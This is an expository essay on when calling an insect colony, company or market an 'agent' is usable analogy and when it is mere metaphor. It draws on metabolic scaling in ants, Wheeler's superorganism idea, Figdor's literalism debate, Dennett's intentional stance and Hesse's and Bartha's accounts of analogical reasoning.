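# Calling a collective an agent: telling usable analogy from metaphor in insect colonies, organisations and socio-technical systems

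## Agency, organisms and organisations: the terms of the comparison

Biologists, managers and journalists routinely write sentences such as "The swarm chose the better nest", "The company wants growth" and "The market decided". Choosing, wanting and deciding are primarily things that a single animal or person does, but these sentences attribute them to several thousand bees, a workforce, and everyone who bought or sold a share that afternoon. Some sentences of this kind are true, or close enough to true that one can reason from them, while others are merely decorative. The difference is easy to miss because the grammar is the same in both cases.

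### Basic terms

An agent is a system that one can describe as pursuing goals by choosing actions based on information about its surroundings. A foraging honeybee is a clear example, since she collects nectar, returns to flower patches where she found plenty and abandons those that have run dry. Even a thermostat just about meets the definition, since one can describe it as aiming at 20 degrees and switching the boiler on or off according to the room's temperature. The definition does not require a brain or feelings, so someone who says only that a colony or a company is an agent is claiming fairly little.

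Evolutionary biologists also use a mathematical definition of an agent. Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, represent an agent as an "optimization program" with three elements: the agent's strategy σ, the set S of all possible strategies, and an objective function F that scores each strategy by how well it serves the agent's objective. A strategy σ* is optimal if F(σ*) ≥ F(α) for every α in S. In their model the agent is an insect colony, its strategy is its entire form, physiology and behaviour, and the score is its expected reproductive success. This definition requires less than the everyday one, because the colony in the model counts as an agent without taking in information or making choices. Natural selection sorts between colonies over generations instead.

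The parts of a collective are its members, and the whole is the collective itself. The parts of the swarm are bees, and those of the company include at least its employees, though it is debatable whether shareholders, contracts and software also count as parts.

A level is the scale at which someone describes a system, either that of its parts or that of the whole. *Revising the Superorganism* (Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno, 2019) reviews one account of how honeybees divide their labour. According to this account, bees differ in how far the pollen stores must fall before they go out for more. The most sensitive bees leave first, and their loads refill the stores, so the others never react. This describes the colony at the level of its parts. The same events can be described just as truly at the level of the whole by saying that the colony keeps itself stocked with pollen.

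A superorganism is a group of organisms, typically a colony of social insects, so integrated that biologists describe it as an organism itself. The standard example is the honeybee colony, in which one queen reproduces while tens of thousands of workers nurse the brood, build comb, store food and forage. A socio-technical system consists of people, rules and machines that work together. A stock exchange, for example, combines traders, a rulebook and software that matches buyers to sellers. Almost any company is also a socio-technical system.

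### Six features of an agent

Calling something an agent attributes several properties to it. In a single animal, such as a dog, these properties occur together so reliably that people rarely check for each one separately.

1. A boundary: the dog's skin and immune system separate what belongs to the dog from what does not.
2. Goals of its own: the dog looks for food for itself, and its heart, liver and legs all serve that same end.
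3. Choice: the dog goes to one of two bowls because of what it smells there, and would have gone to the other had someone swapped the contents.
4. Consistent beliefs and preferences: a dog that prefers meat to biscuit and biscuit to carrot will, most of the time, prefer meat to carrot, and it does not expect its owner behind two doors at once.
5. Learning and intelligence: the dog changes its behaviour after experience and can find its way round a fence that it has never met before.
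6. Awareness and responsibility: the dog presumably feels it when someone treads on its paw. Responsibility asks for more, and the only animals that people seriously hold to account are human beings who could have known better and acted otherwise.

A collective can have some of the six features without the others. An ant colony may have a sharp boundary but no awareness. A market may respond to news within seconds even though its members want opposite things. So the question of whether a collective "is an agent" usually has no single answer, and good evidence for one feature does not establish the other five.

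### A comparison that predicts and one that only colours

Animals use energy at a rate R that rises with body mass M, and biologists summarise the relation as R = aM^b. The exponent b is usually between 0.5 and 1, so a big animal uses less energy per gram than a small one. If b is 0.75, an animal ten times as heavy uses about 5.6 times the energy.

An ant colony can be treated as one body whose mass is that of the whole colony. Researchers estimate its metabolic rate from the carbon dioxide it gives off in a measuring chamber. If the colony is like an animal, b should again fall below 1. Geometry alone, however, would suggest an exponent of 1. As Pequeno and Glazier (2025) explain in *Divergent evolution of colony‐level metabolic scaling in ants*, a colony grows by adding separate, movable bodies, so its total surface grows in proportion to its total volume. Yet the earlier measurements they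 cite showed that metabolic rate in active colonies scales much as it does in single animals. Their own data covered 51 ant species, with colonies from 0.0002 to 57 grams. Colony mass, diet and the presence of differently sized workers together accounted for about 96% of the variation in metabolic rate. The exponent was higher in species that feed higher up the food chain and in species whose workers differ in size. Ecology also shifts the exponent in single animals.

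This is an analogy, meaning a stated mapping of parts and relations from a familiar system (the source) to the system under study (the target) that yields conclusions that can turn out false. Mass maps to mass and metabolic rate to metabolic rate, and an exponent of 1 would have counted against the analogy. For this one feature the match is also close, meaning that the parts and relations correspond one to one and the same law describes both systems.

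The law may have different causes in animals and colonies. Biologists have traced the curve in animals to heat balance, oxygen transport and the delivery of nutrients. *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* gives a reason to doubt that these causes operate in colonies, which is that most of the experiments took place in laboratories, where the ants had unlimited food and air reached the centre of the colony. Colony size does affect metabolic rate, since experimenters who changed the size also changed the rate. But this may be because larger colonies contain larger workers, which respire less per gram, or more idle workers, or workers that specialise more. This is a loose match, meaning that something in the target fills a similar role, but the relations differ or hold only under some conditions.

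How much the close match proves about the colony as a unit depends on which of these causes produces it. If large workers produce the curve, it only reflects the bodies of the colony's members. *Reverse social contagion as a mechanism for regulating mass behaviors* goes further and concludes that the right unit for an ant is its colony. It bases this claim partly on the familiar scaling with colony mass and partly on a model of how contacts between ants regulate their activity. The claim has to rest mainly on the model, because the curve alone is compatible with more ordinary explanations.

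*Metaphors and the market* (Morris, Sheldon and colleagues, 2006) distinguished descriptions of prices as living things that act, such as a Nasdaq that "climbed", from descriptions of prices as objects that outside forces push around, such as an index that "dropped off a cliff". In an experiment, investors who read the first kind were more likely to expect the day's trend to continue than investors who read the second kind or a plain report. They had no good reason to expect this, because day-to-day price movements are close to a random walk, in which today's direction does not predict tomorrow's.

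Morris and colleagues found that end-of-day commentary on the television channel CNBC used more language of action on days when prices rose, especially when they rose steadily, in both good and bad years. The commentators chose this language because a rising line on a chart looks like something alive, not because they had found a goal in the market.

This is metaphor in the sense used here, a comparison with no fixed mapping. It suggests or persuades without committing the speaker to a particular conclusion. A fall the next morning would not have refuted the commentator who wrote "climbed", but the readers still drew a poor conclusion. "The market decided" has the same defect, though a speaker could repair it by stating what in the market corresponds to the options, the information and the act of deciding, and what observation would show the claim to be wrong.

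### Wheeler's ant colony and the word "superorganism"

People have long compared societies with bodies. According to *Superorganism Concept* (Starr, 2020), the comparison gave entomologists the words "queen", "worker" and "soldier", but they treated it as a more or less casual metaphor until the American zoologist William Morton Wheeler, the leading ant specialist of the day, took it seriously. Wheeler prepared a lecture on the subject for the Marine Biological Laboratory at Woods Hole in 1910 and published it in 1911.

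Wheeler, in *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, defined an organism as a coordinated, and therefore individual, system of activities directed at feeding itself, producing other systems like itself, and protecting itself and usually its offspring. He claimed that the colony is "a true organism and not merely the analogue of the person", where "person" meant a single many-celled body. This claim of identity is stronger than a claim of analogy, but his evidence was a list of correspondences. The colony acts as a unit and resists fusion with others. It can last thirty or forty years, although its workers live only three or four. The fertile queen and the young males and females correspond to the germ line, the cells that pass on heredity, and the sterile workers and soldiers correspond to the soma, the rest of the body.

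Some of these correspondences are more useful than others. When Wheeler compares the colony to a gigantic single-celled creature, with the nest for its shell and files of workers for its feelers, he gives the reader little more than a picture. His comparison with healing is far better, because one can test it by removing ants. A queen with enough fat reserves will rear a new brood if a young colony loses its workers, and a worker will often begin to lay eggs if the colony loses its queen. Wheeler admitted that this second repair is incomplete in ants, since such a worker is unfertilised and cannot produce new workers or queens.

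The playwright Maurice Maeterlinck had written of a "spirit of the hive" that regulates births and orders the massacre of the males. Wheeler thought that the colony, like the body, had no such ruler, and he left open the question of how the parts come to cooperate. Being an organism in Wheeler's sense is different from being an agent. An oak feeds, reproduces and protects itself but makes few choices, while a company may pursue goals and never reproduce.

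The word "superorganism" does not appear in the 1911 essay, although later authors often credit it to that essay. In *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, Boomsma and Gawne (2018) trace the word to the sociologist Herbert Spencer, who applied it to human societies in 1885, and date Wheeler's use of it to 1928. The idea then lost favour. In 1967 the ant biologist E. O. Wilson doubted that anyone would use the term again except as a metaphor.

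The term "superorganism" came back in 1989, when David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober proposed that a group counts as one when natural selection between groups outweighs selection among the members within each group. Canciani and colleagues describe this as a narrowing, because Wheeler had asked about the colony's physiology as well as its evolution, while most later authors ask only about selection. Boomsma and Gawne complain that the term has grown too broad, and would reserve it for colonies whose queens and workers belong to permanently distinct physical castes. Both complaints are fair, because the modern test has fewer conditions than Wheeler's, so more kinds of group can pass it.

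A proof now supports the evolutionary claim for colonies with fixed castes. In Twyman and Gardner's model, only queens reproduce, so all selection acts between colonies, and the change that selection produces in a trait's average genetic value equals the covariance between a colony's expected reproductive success and its genetic value. They use this result to derive six links between selection and optimisation. One is that if every colony already does as well as it possibly could, selection produces no expected change in the frequency of any gene. The links hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine the colony's traits, though when the workers' genes contribute, one of the six is vacuous unless the workers are related to the queen. Companies and markets have no counterpart to the sole reproducing queen, so the proof does not support the claim that "the company wants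 growth".

### What depends on the answer

Whether we take "the company wants growth" literally most immediately affects what we predict. If we do, we will expect the company to try a second market when a regulator closes the first, and to keep trying after its present managers leave. If the sentence is shorthand for one chief executive's ambitions, we should not expect those efforts to continue after she leaves.

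How we describe a colony also affects how we explain it. Most researchers explain the order in a large insect colony by self-organisation, meaning local interactions between insects with no higher control. Canciani and colleagues use the honeybee to argue that this explanation is incomplete, because the colony's organisation also regulates its members from above. A biologist who accepts the first view would look for the rules that individual bees follow, while one who accepts the second would look for the arrangements that adjust those rules.

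An ant example from the same authors shows why it helps anyone who wants to change a collective to describe both the whole and its parts. In some species of the genus *Pheidole*, soldiers give off a chemical that stops larvae from becoming soldiers. When there are too many soldiers, fewer larvae develop into them, and when there are too few, more do. The colony as a whole therefore holds its ratio of soldiers to small workers near a set value. An experimenter who tries to lower that ratio by removing soldiers will see the colony replace them within a few worker generations. She can predict this from the description of the whole, but she needs the description of the parts to see that the chemical signal is a better place to intervene.

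Companies raise the same practical problem, and also the question of blame. Suppose sales staff mislead customers to meet their targets. If the fault lies with a few dishonest people, dismissing them solves the problem. If the targets would lead almost any replacement to do the same, the dismissals change little, and the case for penalising the company, or whoever set the targets, is much stronger. Saying "the market decided" can hide the question of who is at fault altogether, because nobody can fine a market, dismiss it or ask it for reasons.

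## Deciding what kind of claim is being made

"The swarm chose the better nest" can express at least four different claims. For example, one biologist may mean it literally, another may be using "chose" as a defined term, and a journalist may be using it only as a metaphor.

| Reading | The sentence is true if | The speaker owes |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | the swarm did the same kind of thing that a person does in choosing a flat | evidence that choosing is one capacity in people and swarms, and an account of the differences |
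| Technical | the swarm met a stated, thinner definition of "choose" | the definition, and observations that satisfy it |
| As-if | the swarm behaved as something would that wanted a good nest and picked accordingly | correct predictions that a simpler description would have missed |
| Metaphorical | no definite condition holds; taken at its word it is false, and a listener can only find it apt or inept | nothing, until the speaker draws a conclusion from it |

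García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, sorts most of these options by asking first whether the sentence means anything, then, if it does, whether it is literal, and, if it is literal, whether the verb refers to the same property as it does in people. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker answer no to the first question when the sentence is about a brain or a neuron, because they hold that it is nonsense to say of either what one can only say of a whole creature. This classification leaves out the as-if reading because that reading concerns what makes such a sentence true of anything, people included.

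### The case for the literal reading

The philosopher Carrie Figdor has argued at length for reading biologists' descriptions literally. In 1962 the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described a cell in the visual system as "preferring" a slit of a certain width and orientation, and other researchers have since reported that plants decide and bacteria communicate. Figdor holds that the verbs in such reports refer to the same capacities in humans and non-humans, a view she calls literalism.

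In *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, Figdor (2014) argued partly from language. Some verbs apply literally to only one kind of subject. Only dancers literally pirouette, so a planet "pirouettes" metaphorically, but planets and dancers both literally rotate. If psychological verbs applied only to people, they would be restricted in the way "pirouette" is, and many are not. In WordNet, a large database of English word meanings, the two most common senses of "prefer" (to like better, and to opt for) are not restricted to humans, while a rare legal sense, to favor one creditor over another, is. Figdor also used a standard test for double meanings, which applies one verb to two subjects. "John and his driver's license expired last Thursday" is funny because "expired" means something different for each subject. She finds no such effect in saying that infants and neurons both "habituate",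 or respond less to what has become familiar.

If Figdor is right, the linguistic evidence puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls "the swarm chose" a metaphor, but it doesn't show that the sentence is true. Literalism, as Figdor explains in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, is a claim about what such statements mean, and research is needed to find out whether they are true.

In *2. The Evidence*, a blog post about her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Figdor distinguishes two kinds of evidence that such research can provide. A qualitative analogy rests on similar behaviour or structure. For example, someone might say that a swarm chose a cavity, on the grounds that scouts inspected several and the whole swarm then flew to one of them. A quantitative analogy extends a mathematical model to a new domain. For instance, scientists have extended the Lotka-Volterra equations, which describe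 how predator and prey numbers rise and fall together, from fish in the Adriatic to foxes and rabbits, and to wages and jobs.

Figdor's main example is the drift-diffusion model of simple choices between two options, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed from experiments on people. The model treats deciding as a noisy build-up of evidence x, which starts at zero and changes in each short interval dt by

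dx = v dt + s dW.

The drift v is the average rate at which evidence accumulates, and s dW is random noise of size s. The decision comes when x reaches a threshold, +a for one option or −a for the other. Harder tasks have a smaller v. With v and s both equal to 1, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 increases accuracy from about 88% to about 98%, but decisions take roughly two and a half times as long. People and fruit flies both show this trade-off between speed and accuracy. DasGupta and colleagues (2014) had flies distinguish two concentrations of an odour, and the flies did worse as the concentrations became more alike, as the model predicts. Flies with a mutation in the gene FoxP, which researchers associate with speech and motor disorders in humans, took longer to reach a similar accuracy.

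Figdor ranks quantitative analogy above qualitative analogy because whether a model fits is not up to researchers. We judge whether behaviour is similar by starting from what looks familiar to us, and a fly does not look very familiar, but we can test whether its response times follow the model's curve. Smortchkova, in a review of *Pieces of Mind*, reports the related reason that a quantitative analogy can challenge the human standard for a word such as "decide", while a qualitative one leaves it in place.

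Figdor then adapts an old argument for the existence of other minds. People infer that others have mental states because others behave like them, and a single explanation for everyone's behaviour is better than two. If a model of how people choose also fits flies, the simplest hypothesis is that "evidence" and "decision time" stand for the same processes in both. Anyone who accepts the argument for other people needs an independent reason to reject it for flies.

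Bennett and Hacker would object that this confuses wholes with their parts when the subject is a neuron. Figdor answers with the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a planet and the atomic nuclei in it, which can both correctly be said to rotate. The point also applies to collectives, since a scout and its swarm may both choose a cavity. But Figdor's case studies are plants, bacteria, flies and neurons. She regards the restriction to biology as empirical and perhaps temporary, so someone who takes "the company wants growth" literally can use her form of argument but has to find the evidence elsewhere.

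### Does a shared model show a shared capacity?

Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, objects that a model can fit a new domain that lacks the thing the model was built to describe. Equations for the flow of liquids also predict the flow of cars and teach us something about traffic, but nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. A purely mathematical model describes the relations between quantities but not their causes, so two systems can share the mathematics and little else. Drayson adds that the drift-diffusion model never showed that people make decisions. Psychologists assumed this when they built it, so it is hard to see how the model could establish that flies make decisions.

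She also points to evidence on the other side. Psychologists have models of decision-making in which a person frames a problem, recalls the options, picks a rule and applies it, and neuroscientists have models of the brain activity involved. Although one other model fits flies, nobody has successfully applied these models to them, and flies lack the relevant brain structures or reasoning skills.

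Figdor had partly foreseen this. She concedes in her book that if the drift-diffusion model fitted a body of water, scientists would have good reasons to deny that the water decides, although the fit would still be some evidence that it does. She gives less weight to the models that fail for flies, because she thinks they take an idealised, hyper-rational human as the standard. Drayson replies that the drift-diffusion model also began with humans, so the same criticism should apply to it. In *Why literalism is still the best game in town*, Figdor (2020) answers Drayson and her other critics and concludes that literalism is stronger after the exchange.

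García Rodríguez makes a similar point. He quotes Figdor's own remark that the fly experiment did not aim to show that flies make decisions. It tested whether a mutation affected their decision-making. A good fit may therefore support finer claims, such as that flies accumulate evidence, but only if we already grant that they decide. Figdor responded that her case rests mainly on scientific practice, and that scientists who extend a model may properly assume that flies are doing something cognitive. In *Reply to Figdor*, García Rodríguez (2020) agrees that scientists may assume this, but says that a philosopher asking whether the word "decide" applies to flies may not.

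Drayson's traffic example shows that the same equations can fit two systems that don't share a capacity. It is a weaker objection to Figdor's more careful claim, that a fit gives strong but provisional evidence and a reason to look further. Looking further quickly settles the traffic case, since each car has a driver and a destination and drops of water have neither. It also helps with markets. The drift-diffusion model is a random walk with a drift and two thresholds added, so it looks a little like the daily movement of share prices. But the thresholds, which represent reaching a decision, have no counterpart in the market, because there is no price at which a question is settled and trading stops.

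### A thinner sense of the word

Machery (2020), in *What do plants and bacteria want?*, gives a more ordinary explanation of the biologists' sentences. He argues that most of them extend senses the words already had, possibly behaviourist senses that refer only to patterns of behaviour. For example, Schwitzgebel (2015), in *Do Neurons Literally Have Preferences?*, found some 22,000 Google hits for "trees prefer", as in the gardening advice that ash trees prefer moist soil. The gardener means that ash grows best there and has no view about what the tree would like. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post similarly proposed defining a neuron's preference as its tuning, the relation between some feature of a stimulus and how fast the neuron fires. On this definition, a neuroscientist could replace the word with a graph.

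"The swarm chose nest A" could be defined just as modestly, for example to mean that scouts visited at least two sites and the whole swarm then settled in A. An observer with binoculars can check whether this is true, and it implies nothing about what the swarm wanted.

In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor considers this type of view the strongest rival to her own and distinguishes two versions. In the first, "decide" refers to mere behaviour in flies and to a real capacity in people. Figdor asks for a principle that draws this line without assuming from the start that only humans count, and says she has not found one. She does not object to a behaviourist who treats flies and people alike. In the second version, flies have a diluted form of the human capacity. Figdor compares this to calling a mantis shrimp's vision inferior to ours because it is different. In her 2014 paper,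 she also observed that writers usually mark a large change of meaning at first, for example with scare quotes, but that biologists typically do not.

These replies work well against anyone who treats the non-human case as second-rate. They seem weaker against Machery, because nobody needs to mark a sense that is already old, and because a thin sense can apply to people as well as to plants. Smortchkova's review gives him some further support, because the models that Figdor extends were already highly abstract when psychologists applied them to people. When "decide" is applied to the fly, it may therefore be a scientific term that had already lost its ordinary meaning.

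The main danger of the technical reading is that speakers forget their own definitions. An analyst may define "the company wants growth" as "its revenue has risen in most of the last few years", and the claim may be true in that sense. If she then predicts that the company will fight a regulator that tries to limit its growth, she is using the ordinary sense of "wants", for which she has given no evidence.

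### The as-if reading and Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked what we gain by describing a system in psychological terms, and distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. We take the physical stance when we predict from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. We take the design stance when we assume it will do what it was designed to do, as we do with an alarm clock. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs, and then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true. People play chess against computers this way, because they cannot follow the electronics but can expect a good program to find a good move.

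On this reading, "the swarm chose the better nest" is true if the intentional stance works for swarms. A few correct predictions are not enough to show this, as Dennett illustrated with a lectern. Someone could correctly predict that a lectern will not move by saying that it wants to stay where it is, but anyone could make the same prediction without attributing a desire to it. The speaker therefore has to show that the agent description does better than a simpler one, and formal tests exist for this.

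Philosophers disagree about whether a system is really an agent if treating it as one successfully predicts its behaviour. Dennett thought that having beliefs and wants, even for people, is nothing more than being reliably and extensively predictable in this way. In his view, the stance picks out real patterns in behaviour that someone using only physics would miss. His opponents hold that beliefs and wants are inner states, which a system might lack however well it behaves. García Rodríguez imagines a sole surviving human among automata that look and act exactly like people. The survivor wrongly concludes that they have minds. Dennett's opponents would find the mistake obvious, but Dennett would have trouble seeing what the survivor had got wrong, since crediting the automata with beliefs and wants would predict their behaviour as well as it did people's.

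The intentional stance does not distinguish between people and swarms, so, as Figdor points out, it does not support the claim that people really choose while swarms only seem to. Anyone who wants to make that distinction has to bring in a theory of what people have inside them and show that swarms lack it.

Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts the general approach but wants a stricter condition. He would allow talk of beliefs and wants only where it unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A dog may dig under the fence, wait by the gate and whine at the door. These actions are physically very different, but "she wants to get out" unites them. A thermostat doesn't meet the condition, because the same mechanism does the same thing each time the room cools. The condition is useful for collectives because one can apply it without settling what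 beliefs are. If a company cuts prices in one country, buys a rival in another and lobbies for a looser merger law in a third, "it wants growth" may connect actions that no single routine would explain.

### Metaphors that lead somewhere

A metaphor can be useful before anyone can say exactly what it means. Boyd (1979), in *Metaphor and theory change*, argued that some metaphors help scientists develop theories, even in fairly mature sciences. His best-known example compares the mind to a computer. Psychologists who began to speak of "storing" and "retrieving" memories could not yet say what in the brain these words referred to. The comparison gave them a rough idea of where to look, and they expected research to make the terms more exact. Boyd saw metaphor as one of several ways scientists fit their language to the causal structure of the world. Cummiskey (2010), in *Reference Failure and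 Scientific Realism*, uses the idea of these "theory constitutive" metaphors to explain how a term can have a sense that guides what it refers to before anyone has a full theory.

Wheeler's comparison of an ant colony's recovery with healing was useful as a guiding metaphor because it suggested experiments. Anyone who uses a guiding metaphor should offer questions that research can answer and, eventually, either replace the metaphor with better terms or admit that it is no longer useful. Financial journalists have said for generations that the market "climbed", and nobody has investigated the word as a literal description.

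### Checking a claim by its consequences

An anonymous reviewer of Figdor's 2014 paper remarked that reporting a person's preference lets us infer many other things, while reporting a neuron's is only a colourful way of describing what it did. Figdor thought that the remark assumed what it needed to prove, but it does suggest a practical check, which is to list what would follow if the sentence were literally true of a person and then ask the speaker which of these consequences she will defend for the collective. If she defends nearly all of them, she means the sentence literally. If she defends a short, definite list, she is probably using a technical sense, and if she defends only predictions of behaviour, she is probably making an as-if claim. If she defends none, the sentence is a metaphor.

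A claim that drops an item may still be literal. García Rodríguez suggests that psychological categories resemble the category of fruit, whose members each have some features from an open list, but not all the same ones. A cucumber is a fruit even though people rarely eat it for dessert. So the check will not always settle whether a claim is literal or technical, but it does establish what a listener can rely on.

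Saying that a bee swarm chose a nest site can be compared with saying that a family chose a house. The statement about the family implies that it had at least two options, that what it learned about them made the difference, so that it would have bought the other house had their merits been reversed, that a close call would take longer or be more likely to go wrong, and that it ended up with one house. It also implies that the family had beliefs and wants that explain the choice, and that someone in the family can give reasons for it and perhaps regrets it. A biologist could defend the first four implications for a swarm and test them with nest boxes whose size she controls. Mathematical models of bee swarms help with the one about close calls. She would probably hesitate over beliefs and would give up the claims about reasons and regret. But a person who takes half a second to say which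 of two lights is brighter has no reasons to offer either, and we still say that he decided. A speaker can therefore defend a substantial claim about the swarm, and the remaining dispute is mostly about whether the full human word is the right one for it.

A person who wants promotion will give up other things for it, try another route when one closes, act on her beliefs about what will help, and feel disappointed if she fails. Much of this carries over to a company that "wants growth". It may accept lower profits for years to gain customers. Its wants can also combine with its beliefs. Another reader of Schwitzgebel's post observed that his dog Toby prefers hamburger but leaves it on the counter because he expects a telling-off, and that no such sentence would work for a neuron. A similar sentence works easily for a company, which may prefer to expand abroad by buying another company but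 stay at home because it expects the regulator to block the purchase. Board minutes could show that this was the reasoning. But most speakers would ascribe disappointment only to the people who work there.

Nearly all the evidence about the company is qualitative, though. Smortchkova asks how to extend psychological words without quantitative analogies, and a company seems to be such a case. The speaker has to rely on budgets, minutes and what happened when the managers changed. This evidence may still show that the want belongs to three directors and not to the company.

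Finally, suppose a commentator says "the market decided that the merger was a mistake" after the buyer's shares have fallen. A committee that decided this would have considered the question and combined its members' opinions into one verdict, which it could explain and which would stand until somebody reopened the matter. If challenged, the commentator will probably defend only the claim that the news came out, many people sold and the price fell. Some of them may have sold because they disliked the merger, others because they needed cash or saw the price falling. The commentator can define "decided" as a fall of this kind, but then has to drop "that the merger was a mistake", which was the interesting part of the sentence. Keeping it would require evidence that the sellers' opinion of the merger caused the fall. A useful first check would be whether shares in similar companies with no merger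 to announce held steady on the same day.

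## Setting out the comparison part by part

If someone means a claim about a collective literally, technically or as-if, and not as a metaphor, they still have to show that the comparison with a person or an animal supports it. They can do this in five steps. Suppose someone says that a supermarket chain wants growth, and expects the chain to behave like an ambitious employee.

1. Name the source and the target. The source is a person who wants promotion, and the target is this particular chain, not companies in general.
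2. State the one conclusion sought. Here it is that the chain will expand abroad if a regulator stops it from buying more shops at home, much as the employee would apply elsewhere if her own firm passed her over.
3. Fill in a table with one column for the source and one for the target, listing known likenesses, known differences and open points. Both give up something for the goal, since the employee works late and the chain accepts lower profits. One difference is that the employee remains the same person for years, while the chain replaces its managers. Whether the chain's aim would survive such a change is an open point.
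4. Mark the causal relations within each column. The employee looks elsewhere because her ambition outlasts the disappointment. Something in the chain has to do the same job, such as a bonus scheme that pays managers for higher sales.
5. Decide whether the conclusion depends on a likeness or on a difference. This one depends on a likeness, namely that the aim persists after a setback. If the bonus scheme stays in place when managers leave, the difference between one person and a series of managers does little harm.

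A comparison cannot support a conclusion that depends on a difference between the two things compared. It only draws attention to a fact about the collective, and the speaker should argue directly from that fact.

The second step should also make clear how strong the conclusion is. An analogy may make a hypothesis probable, or only show that it is worth investigating. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Darwin wrote in an 1860 letter that the analogy with domestic breeding, together with what people knew of the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He then proposed to see how many facts natural selection explained.

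The philosopher Mary Hesse introduced the two-column table in the 1960s, using terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. Keynes called the known likenesses the positive analogy, the known differences the negative analogy, and the points not yet known to be likenesses or differences the neutral analogy. The conclusion of an argument by analogy is always one of the neutral points. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life. Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, turn on an axis, have at least one moon and are subject to gravity, and Earth has life, so perhaps Mars does too.

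Hesse called the relations across such a table horizontal and those down a column vertical. Earth's moon corresponds to the moons of Mars, which is a horizontal relation. If having a moon helps to make life possible on Earth, that is a vertical relation. Reid's argument depends on vertical relations, because the similarities he cites support his conclusion only if they bear on why Earth has life.

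### Why counting likenesses fails

Filling in the table and seeing which list is longer is a tempting way to judge the analogy. Let n be the number of known likenesses, r the number of features that only the source has, and s the number that only the target has. A simple rule would give the conclusion some support p > 0 whenever n is at least 1, and p would increase with n and decrease with r and s.

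The philosopher Peter Achinstein found an example that makes this rule look absurd. He compared the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "is congruent with" (has the same length as) among line segments. Everything stands in each relation to itself. If A stands in it to B, then B stands in it to A. If A stands in it to B and B to C, then A stands in it to C. Swans and line segments therefore match perfectly in these respects. Swans of the same colour usually gather in groups, so the rule would give some support to the idea that congruent line segments do too. But the shared logical features have nothing to do with why swans flock, so they should give no support.

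An extra likeness can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is today, so it resembles Antarctica more closely now than it did then. But cold hinders life, so ancient Mars is the better candidate for life.

Textbook advice to look for many likenesses and few differences is therefore of little help, and it can conflict with other textbook advice. This is why later readers disagreed about Reid's argument. Susan Stebbing found it "not unplausible" because he claimed so little, while John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because we know so little about what else might matter. Claims about collectives raise the same problem. A company may resemble an animal in that it has a head office, grows and outlives its founders, but we can't tell from these three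 likenesses whether it will stick to a plan.

### Connections within each column

Hesse proposed conditions that concern the vertical relations. Her causal condition requires that the feature we want to carry over be causally related to the known likenesses in the source, and that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of causal relation could hold in the target. Her no-essential-difference condition requires that the known differences include none of the source's essential properties or causal relations. She counted a property as essential if it was closely causally related to the known likenesses. For instance, physicists had developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat with a flowing fluid. A fluid is conserved as it flows, and Hesse thought the analogy was no longer acceptable once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved.

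Both conditions are useful but slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Points also attracted the fluid, so he predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and attraction to points, only that they regularly occurred together, but his argument was still good.

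The other condition is flawed because what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. An ant colony consists of separate bodies, which matters a lot when we ask how its energy use rises with size, but much less when we ask whether it can pick the better of two nests.

Hesse's third condition was that source and target must share observable properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects it because analogies based only on shared mathematics have been very influential in physics. For collectives, the condition would also exclude comparisons based only on a shared model of decision-making.

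The philosopher Paul Bartha refined Hesse's approach by examining the vertical relation before the likenesses. His first requirement, prior association, is a clear connection in the source between the known likenesses and the feature to be carried over. This connection can be a cause, a mathematical proof, a function or a statistical correlation. His second requirement, potential for generalisation, is some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it.

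Bartha illustrates this with rectangles. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, so we might guess that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To find out which of the many differences between rectangles and boxes matter, we write out the proof for rectangles, list the assumptions it uses, and check whether any of them is known to have no counterpart in three dimensions.

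The same method works for collectives. Twyman and Gardner's proof depends on a sole reproducing queen, and companies don't have one, so this difference is critical. Insects and employees also differ in their number of legs, but that difference doesn't affect the proof.

### Six questions to ask

Psychologists have studied which comparisons people find convincing. *The shift from metaphor to analogy in Western science* (Gentner and Jeziorski, 1993) uses structure-mapping theory, in which an analogy carries a system of relations from the source to the target, whatever the individual objects are like. For example, Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system. The sun attracts the planets and is more massive than they are, and this causes them to revolve around it. That system of relations carries over to the nucleus and its electrons, but the sun's heat and yellow colour do not.

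Gentner and Jeziorski list six principles that modern scientists tacitly follow. Each can be turned into a question about a collective.

| Principle | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Structural consistency | Does each part of the source correspond to one part of the collective, and to the same one throughout? |
| Relational focus | Would the comparison survive if the parts looked different and had different names? |
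| Systematicity | Do the likenesses belong to one connected explanation? |
| No extraneous associations | Does each link show something that source and collective have in common? |
| No mixed analogies | Do the likenesses all come from the same source? |
| Analogy is not causation | Has the speaker mistaken an influence on the collective for a likeness to it? |

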